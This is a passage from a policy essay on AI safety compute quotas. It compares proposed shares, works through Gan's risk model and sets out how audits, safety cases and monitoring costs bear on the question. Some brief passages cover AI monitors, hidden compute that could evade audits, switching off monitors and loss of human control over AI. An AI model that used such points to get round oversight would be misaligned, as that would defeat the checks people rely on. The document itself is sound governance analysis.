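(x / x₀)^ε

where x is the new share of compute, x₀ is the original share, and ε is 1/2 in the example. Halving the share therefore reduces the pace to about 71%. Applied to the various proposals, the formula gives:

| Change | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Pace of capability research |
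|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% | 45% | 100% |
| 25% for safety, taken from customers | 50% | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| 25% for safety, taken from capability research | 30% | 25% | 45% | 77% |
| Minimum shares of 70% and 25% | 5% | 25% | 70% | 32% |
| 15% cap, with the rest going to customers | 15% | 5% | 80% | 55% |

A rule that fixes only the safety share, at 25%, allows both the second and third rows. The company could keep developing more dangerous models at full speed while its customers lost 44% of their compute. Lifland and colleagues avoid this by fixing the customers' share too.

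Slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to existing models and delays the benefits of new ones. Gan finds that the cheaper source of resources for extra safety work depends mainly on what happens to the research compute at the end of the period. If most of it can serve customers immediately, delay is expensive and the resources should come from serving customers. If it can't, some should come from capability research too. The answer also depends on how much the company spends on research. According to its 2026 accounts, one frontier developer devoted at least 73% of its compute spending to uses other than serving paying customers, which is enough in Gan's model to make capability research the cheaper source.

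In Gan's main example, customers give up about 2.1 months' worth of services, at the average rate they would normally receive them during the period. The extra safety work reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. These figures depend on assumptions about how dangerous AI is and how well safety research works, so they don't establish that any particular quota would save lives. But they suggest a quota could be worth a noticeable loss to customers if the assumptions are even roughly right.

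Gan also tests whether a regulator can safely choose a constant share before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. Within the range tested, choosing early works almost as well as choosing with that knowledge, unless the safety work also improves capabilities. This supports a simple rule, but the test compares constant shares only with each other. When customers pay, Gan finds it better to use more of the safety compute early, because knowledge gained in the first months reduces the danger in every later month.

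### A quarter, by comparison with nuclear power

Most of these percentages come with little explanation of how they were derived. An exception is the figure that LessWrong contributor ptd (2026) proposes in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*. Companies would commit to using 25% of their compute for safety by the time their models reached 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test results into one score. The share would rise as models improved further. If companies would not commit, ptd wants people to push for governments to pressure them.

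The 25% comes from nuclear power. According to ptd, safety often accounts for 20–30% of a nuclear plant's capital cost, at the lower bound, and 25% is the midpoint. The 205 comes from comparing disasters:

1. Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident, did about $700 billion of damage.
2. The most damaging AI attack so far, arguably the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, did $3–6 billion, at a time when the strongest public model scored 169.
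3. Five points on the index used to correspond to a doubling in the length of the tasks that models could complete. For simplicity, ptd treats five points as a doubling of the danger.

Going from $4.5 billion, the middle of the range for Binance, to $700 billion takes about 7.3 doublings. At five points per doubling, that adds 36 points to 169, for a total of 205.

The threshold is less precise than it looks. A starting figure of $3 billion would put it at 208, and $6 billion would put it at 203. If the danger doubled every ten points instead of every five, it would be about 242. The calculation also assumes that the damage from the worst attack grows in step with the length of the tasks a model can do. There is no strong reason to expect this, since the damage also depends on who attacks and how well the target defends itself. ptd admits that the assumption is heavily simplified and inaccurate.

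The nuclear percentage is also a poor guide to how much safety research needs. The money spent on safety in a plant's construction goes to equipment such as containment buildings and backup cooling, which engineers already know how to build. The closest equivalents at an AI company are its sandboxes, filters and monitors, but much of the proposed safety share would go to research on unsolved problems. A quarter of the capital cost may be enough to install known protections, but we can't infer from that how much it would take to develop new ones.

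Nuclear operators also have to show that a plant is safe enough, and their spending on safety depends on the design rather than a fixed percentage. Suppose one reactor needs $2 billion of safety equipment in a total cost of $8 billion, while another has a simpler design that needs only $1 billion in a total of $7 billion. The second could be just as safe, but a rule requiring 25% of the cost to go to safety would penalise it for spending only 14%.

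The comparison is still a useful reply to anyone who considers a quarter absurdly high, because another industry with catastrophic risks has paid a similar share and kept operating. But ptd calls 25% obviously insufficient and recommends it mainly because companies might accept it. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model puts AI that outperforms top experts at about 210, five points above the threshold of 205. Research that expanded only at that threshold could have very little time to produce results.

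### Do the reasons for a fixed share hold?

The proposals measure different things and would bind different people:

| Proposal | Share | Total | Who would be bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | At least one third for safety and ethical use | AI R&D budget | Nobody, because it is an appeal |
| OpenAI's pledge | 20% for superintelligence alignment | Compute secured by July 2023 | OpenAI, by its own promise |
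| Lifland and colleagues | At least 25% for published safety work and 70% for customers | A company's compute | US frontier developers, by government order |
| Larsen and Dean | At most 15% for capability research | A company's compute | Companies that volunteer, and perhaps all of them later |
| ptd | 25% for safety, rising later | A company's compute | Companies, by commitment or under government pressure |

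A share of the budget can pay for people as well as chips. Hong and colleagues' trial with 153 novices needed a laboratory and staff, so a compute quota would have barely helped. Experiments on large models mainly need chips, which a safety team may not be able to buy at any price if the company has reserved them for training. A company could meet one quota and still leave its safety team short of the other resource.

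Supporters of a fixed share can argue that "25%" is easier to understand than a safety case, which may run to hundreds of pages. But the OpenAI pledge was also simple, and people still disagreed about the total, the purpose and the recipient. Outsiders also can't see what share a company set aside unless somebody publishes how it used its compute. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) treats audited reports of this kind as the first step, because a company could otherwise break almost any limit on AI research by using unmonitored chips.

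A fixed share is more useful inside the company. When a launch is close, each request from a safety team competes with work that will bring in revenue within weeks. If the team already has its share, a manager has to break a rule to take it away, not just refuse a request. This was presumably part of the appeal of OpenAI's pledge, which failed because the people who controlled the compute could ignore it without immediate consequences.

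The argument from competition depends on every company following the rule. For example, a company with 100,000 chips that voluntarily reserves 25% of them for safety has 75,000 left for other work, and falls behind a competitor that has 90,000 and reserves none. If the rule applies to both, they have 75,000 and 67,500 left, and the first company keeps its lead.

An American rule would not bind Chinese developers. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, answers that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that this advantage matters more as AI systems do more of the research. The strength of this answer depends on the size of the quota. If the United States had nine units of compute and China had one, and each put half into capability research, the United States would lead by 4.5 units to 0.5. If it then moved 20% of its total compute from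 capability research to safety, it would lead by 2.7 to 0.5. If it left only 5% of its total compute for capability research, it would have 0.45 units and fall slightly behind.

National totals overstate what frontier developers control, so the comparison is crude. It also leaves out that slower progress in the United States would slow China too, which Lifland and colleagues emphasise, because Chinese companies learn from American models and could steal American methods. Parrack adds that compute used to serve customers also strengthens the economy and, if necessary, the military. Even so, the objection about China is weak against a 25% safety share, though much stronger against a plan that nearly stops capability research.

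A mandatory share also needs a legal basis. Lifland and colleagues believe that the government could make companies slow down today with almost no preparation. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog objects that no American statute explicitly mentions allocating compute. Officials would probably have to rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act or the Defense Production Act, and nobody has used either to slow a technology. The Supreme Court has also read the Emergency Economic Powers Act narrowly, ruling six to three that it does not authorise peacetime tariffs. A mandatory share would probably need a new law to survive a lawsuit.

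### Paying for safety without a quota

A government could also make the reallocation conditional on risk. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggests setting risk thresholds for automated AI research. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff into serving customers, building applications, or making the research safer. This avoids spending heavily on safety while the risk is low, but safety research that starts only after a company has crossed a threshold may come too late. OpenAI took only 25 days to go from being unable to rule out critical hacking skills in Astra to confirming them, and few research projects produce much in that time.

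Haykel recommends a 25% tax credit for safety research. Developers of frontier models could claim it if they spent more on qualifying research than in the previous year, published the findings and kept a public safety framework. In Haykel's example, a hypothetical company spends $40 million on such research and receives a benefit of $10 million. A true credit would cut the company's tax bill by $10 million, but Haykel describes the benefit as $10 million of tax-exempt income, which would save only about $2.1 million at the federal corporate rate of 21%. That saving is about 5% of the research cost and seems unlikely to change the plans of a company that spends billions on chips.

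A law requiring a convincing safety case would make companies spend money on safety without setting a percentage. Before a training run, the company would have to pay for whatever tests, monitoring and reviews its argument needed. Many of the proposed quotas cover research, so they would not require this spending. A company could devote 25% of its compute to published safety research and still run a dangerous model without monitoring, as OpenAI did in July.

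However, requiring safety cases would not lead companies to fund all the necessary research either. A company facing a deadline will fund the evidence it needs for its next model, but it has less reason to fund basic interpretability research that may take five years and help its competitors as much as itself. Haykel makes this argument for a subsidy, and it is also the best argument for a fixed share. A government could require a safety case for each dangerous step and reserve a smaller share of compute for research that no single safety case would require. Nobody has yet worked out how large that share should be.

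## Measuring the share and testing whether it helps

Setting a minimum share for safety requires knowing how much developers devote to it now. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that frontier developers measure how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

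### One week at Anthropic

The 6% is a share of research compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. Gan calculates from Anthropic's 2026 accounts that at most 27–38% of the company's compute spending went to serving paying customers. If all the rest went to research, which is a simplification, safety received about 4% of the total.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists reported 2025 cloud compute spending of $6.8 billion for Anthropic and $16.3 billion for OpenAI. 4% of Anthropic's 2025 spending would be about $270 million, and a third of its research compute that year would be about $1.5 billion. The 2026 amounts are much larger because Anthropic's compute spending doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

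Measuring the share over a single week can also mislead. Suppose safety experiments use 6 units of compute and other research uses 94. If a large training run ends and other research drops to 54 units, safety's share rises from 6% to 10% even though safety experiments use no more compute than before. A yearly average would be a better basis for a rule.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, includes Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute doesn't represent the company's whole safety effort. The caveat is fair, since a team that reads transcripts all day costs a lot in salaries but uses little compute. It is also a reason for Anthropic to publish its safety staffing and budget alongside the 6%.

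OpenAI's figure of about 20% for its new monitoring can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 6%. The 20% figure applies only to the work that the monitors cover (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

### From chip logs to a published total

Figures from different companies would be comparable if every company counted in the same way and let an outsider check the result. Larsen and Dean propose a procedure for such compute allocation disclosures:

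1. The company logs every job on its chips. For a research job, the log records the owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and the data. For a job that runs a finished model, it records the model, the amount of text and whether the output feeds into training.
2. Staff convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. People and AI systems then sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't, and estimate how much compute was idle.
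3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, its estimated error and short descriptions of about 30 projects that it says don't improve capabilities. It picks these at random, and projects that use more compute have a greater chance of selection.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

The random sample in the third step takes little effort and helps detect large-scale mislabelling. If 10% of the compute in the "other research" category went to capability research, a sample of 30 projects would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. If only 1% did, the chance would be about 26%. Someone would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from a description written by the company.

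Lifland explains that an auditor must establish both that the compute they can see follows the claimed allocation and that the company has no other compute. Even perfect logs from ten data centres don't show whether the company does its most valuable research in an eleventh, or pays another firm to do it. An auditor could look for hidden chips by comparing the logs with invoices, electricity use and hardware deliveries.

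Larsen and Dean do not think the basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under competitive pressure would look for ways around it. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. In their example, 64% of compute goes to capability research, 4% to other research and 4% to safeguard classifiers, the programs that watch for misuse. The error would be larger than the whole share for other research if it is six points of total compute, and about the same size as that share, almost four points, if it is 6% of the capability figure. An audit this accurate could confirm that a company had cut capability research from 64% to 19%, but it could not reliably distinguish a company that had doubled its safety research from one that had left it unchanged.

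Where companies publish the total also matters, because a chief executive who is liable for it has a strong reason to check it. Larsen and Dean would start with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then move the disclosures into financial reports or another channel where a false statement has legal consequences.

Companies may resist publishing even the totals, as Anthropic's redactions from METR's November report suggest. But a percentage reveals much less than a training method, so companies would have a weaker case for hiding it.

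### 4%, 6% or 11%

A disclosure doesn't settle what the safety share is, because the answer depends on what counts as safety and what it is a share of. The company in Larsen and Dean's example could truthfully announce any of three figures:

| Counted as safety | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other research (4) | All compute (100) | 4% |
| Other research (4) | All research (68) | About 6% |
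| Other research and classifiers (8) | All research and classifiers (72) | About 11% |

The 4% for other research is also an upper limit on safety research, since the category covers any research with little effect on capabilities. The middle figure matches Anthropic's 6%, but Larsen and Dean leave out safety research that improves capabilities, which a developer might count.

Suppose a law required one third of research compute to go to safety. A third of 68 is 22.7, so the company would have to move about 19 points from capability research. If classifiers counted in both the numerator and the denominator, the target would be 24 and the company would have to move 16 points. A rule of 25% of all compute, without classifiers, would require moving 21.

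The company could not meet the one-third rule by taking compute only from its customers. Moving compute from customers to safety would also increase total research compute, so with capability research still at 64% of all compute, safety would need 32%. That is 28 points more than it has now, and more than the company could take from customers. For a company that spends most of its compute on research, requiring a share of research compute for safety therefore partly limits capability research, even if supporters present the rule only as support for safety.

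### What a safety case costs

Another way to judge these percentages is to estimate what a safety case costs. The estimate below is for one case at a hypothetical large developer, and its numbers are guesses. It assumes that a month of one person's work costs $50,000, including overheads.

| Part | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 30 person-months and $2 million of compute | $3.5 million |
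| Red-teaming | 20 person-months and $1 million in rewards | $2 million |
| Writing and internal challenge | 12 person-months | $0.6 million |
| Outside review, two rounds | 8 person-months | $0.4 million |
| Total | 70 person-months and $3 million | $6.5 million |

The figure for outside review has the best support, because Barrett's team spent about four person-months on one round. The figure for evaluations is the most likely to be too low, because a case about biological weapons might need a laboratory trial with human participants, which could cost more than everything else in the table.

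Twelve such cases a year, four for each of three models, would cost $78 million, or about 0.5% of what OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025. If the true cost is three times these guesses, the share is still under 1.5%.

Running the safeguards costs far more than arguing that they work. OpenAI's new monitoring uses classifiers that read the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word). Constantin reports that the company now requires it for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol and for Astra's tool use. If a quarter of OpenAI's 2025 compute had gone to work monitored this way, a 20% overhead would have cost about $800 million, ten times the cost of the twelve cases. OpenAI says it won't charge customers for the monitoring.

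Human oversight costs little by comparison. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and pass only the 50 or so most urgent to people. If each takes two hours to review, which is another guess, that is work for two or three people. Anthropic could review ten times as many with about 25.

With monitoring on this scale, the meaning of a quota would depend on whether it counted the monitors. Suppose half of the example company's capability research, or 32 points of its compute, were monitored with a 20% overhead. If the company bought no more chips, the monitors would take about 5.3 of those points, which is more than all its other research uses. If the quota counted monitors as safety, part of it would go to precautions the company needed anyway, but if it left them out, it would treat a company with excellent monitoring the same as a company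 with none.

The cost of delay is harder to estimate. OpenAI used its pause in the summer for smaller training jobs and tests of its safeguards, so some of the chips stayed in use, but later releases mean lost revenue.

If these guesses are roughly right, writing and reviewing safety cases can't justify reserving a third of a research budget, or even a tenth. Supporters of a large share have to argue that the research it pays for will reduce the danger, or will let developers make arguments that none of them can make today.

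### Gan's model of safety research

Gan's economic model, which covers the 18 months before AI outperforms top experts, also estimates how much extra research might help. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI. At any moment, the danger per month is

(h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

where h is the danger of running models at the current level of capability, k is the danger of training each more capable model, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Slower progress prolongs exposure to h but leaves the total from k unchanged, because developers still take the same steps. Safety knowledge reduces both. Adding up the danger over the whole period gives a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

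Safety knowledge grows each month by

0.086 × [½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)]

where s is the share of compute that goes to safety. Half of the learning at the starting share of 5% needs no dedicated compute, because the company also learns by studying the models it has deployed. The square root means that extra compute brings diminishing returns:

| Safety share | Speed of learning | Time for knowledge to halve the danger |
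|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 8 months |
| 10% | 1.2 | 6.7 months |
| 20% | 1.5 | 5.4 months |

The times are calculated with capability and the pace of research held constant. In the model both rise, so the actual danger can increase even while knowledge accumulates.

Gan lets a regulator take compute from customers, up to a loss of 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period. This reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. At a constant rate, that loss would allow a safety share of 14.8%, but the regulator in these results uses more of the allowance early.

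Both results come from cutting the total danger, H, by about half. The starting probabilities are assumptions, and Gan presents the results as a scenario built on other people's judgements, not as estimates. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose members also proposed the 25% minimum share for safety.

The model's assumption about how productive safety research is comes from the same example. The AI Futures Project judged that the probability would fall from 75% to 40% under a regime of safety cases. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and sets the speed of learning to match. If a year's pause would reduce the probability only to 60%, safety research would be less than half as productive as the model assumes, and giving it a larger share would achieve much less.

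Other assumptions also favour safety research. Knowledge in the main scenario never goes out of date, although in practice a method that works on one AI model may fail on the next. Gan also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses the experts, that the regulator can see how the company uses its compute and can enforce the allocation, and that only one company is involved. Gan represents competitors with a deadline, which limits any delay to 12 months. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), adds rivals to Gan's model.

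The model is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting catastrophe. Its result about timing, for example, depends less on the exact starting probability. If knowledge accumulates and protects people later, a company should expand its safety research well before its models become dangerous. This counts against ptd's plan to require 25% only once models reach a high capability score.

### Four objections to a quota

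A company with a safety quota has an incentive to relabel ordinary research as safety work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) offer a definition of capability work that should hold up when companies adjust their projects to avoid it. They would rather count a harmless project as capability research than miss one that speeds up AI progress, but they exclude work that uses very little compute. They concede that no definition can identify exactly which activities will improve capabilities.

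Their approach suits a cap on capability research better than a minimum for safety research. Under a cap, the auditor only has to judge whether a project improves capabilities. Under a minimum, the auditor must also judge whether it does anything for safety, since a company could fill its quota by running the same test repeatedly. Making companies publish their safety research would expose such waste but would not by itself lead to better research.

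Genuine safety research can also make models more capable. A method that helps a model notice errors in its own reasoning might make it more truthful and also better at hacking. In the previous section's example, moving 20 percentage points of compute from capability research to safety slowed capability research to 77% of its original pace. If a quarter of all safety work advanced capabilities as much as capability research does, the pace would fall only to about 84%.

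Larsen and Dean count all such mixed projects as capability research. That closes the loophole but discourages some of the most useful safety projects, because they would compete with ordinary capability research for the same limited compute. A regulator could let a company count a mixed project as safety if the company published the results and an outside panel agreed that the safety benefit was large. The panel would have to be strict, because every company would apply.

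AI agents weaken the objection that there may be too few good safety projects to absorb a third of a large research budget. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine Claude agents worked on a safety research problem for a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. At that price, $270 million would pay for 15,000 projects of this size.

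But the agents were working on a problem where a score showed whether they were succeeding. No such score exists for whether a model has hidden goals, so a company with 15,000 reports would need people who could tell which ones were right. The experiment also suggests that good safety research can take little compute, which weakens the case for reserving a very large amount. A share that rises by a few percentage points a year would give safety teams time to find projects and hire people to check them.

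The remaining objection is that a company can meet a quota without making anyone safer. A hospital can count infections and reward the wards that reduce them, but an AI company can't count the catastrophes it has prevented. Compute is easy to count, and Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, in a passage quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). Evidence about results is much harder to interpret. For example, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report had several plausible interpretations.

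The share is easy to measure, which is a good reason to publish it but a weaker reason to make it a target. Once a company has to reach 25%, the share becomes a measure of compliance and a worse measure of how much the company values safety.

### A fixed share or a condition on deployment

Lifland distinguishes limits that always apply from limits that depend on a condition, such as the result of a risk assessment. A 25% safety share always applies, whereas a rule of "no adequate case, no deployment" restricts only companies that can't make their case. Which companies it restricts might change from month to month.

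Two hypothetical companies each spend $10 billion a year on compute. The first has a weak model, and the second has a model that can attack well-protected computer systems.

| | 25% safety share | No adequate case, no deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Company with the weak model | Spends $2.5 billion | Spends a few million dollars on a simple case |
| Company with the dangerous model | Spends $2.5 billion and may deploy | May not deploy until its case is adequate, whatever that costs |
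| What outsiders must judge | Which projects count as safety | Whether the argument is good enough |
| Easiest way to cheat | Relabel or pad the research | Write a one-sided case or find a lenient reviewer |

The condition directs money to the dangerous model, where it is needed. But it depends on reviewers making a difficult judgement. If they often approve bad cases, the company with the dangerous model could deploy it after spending much less than $2.5 billion.

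A company would still need to disclose its compute if the condition were chosen, because it could start a forbidden training run, or switch off its monitors, on chips that the auditor doesn't know about.

A condition on deployment also lets research continue. Lifland warns of a "software overhang", a store of better methods that builds up while a company waits for permission to train. Suppose a company's methods become twice as efficient every six months and its next training run has to wait a year. When the regulator approves the run, the company can train a model that would have needed four times as many chips a year earlier. A safety case written before the wait might not cover so large a jump, and someone could steal the methods in the meantime.

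A regulator could avoid this by attaching the condition to research as well. For example, a company without an adequate case would have to cut capability research to 15% of its compute until its case passed, and could use the rest for safety work and serving customers. Its methods would improve more slowly, which would give it a reason to produce better evidence, and it would have spare chips for that work.

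Such a rule would put great pressure on the reviewers. If OpenAI had divided its 2025 compute like the company in Larsen and Dean's example, a failed case would have forced it to move about $150 million of compute a week out of capability research. With that much money at stake, reviewers should not depend on the company for fees, access or future work.
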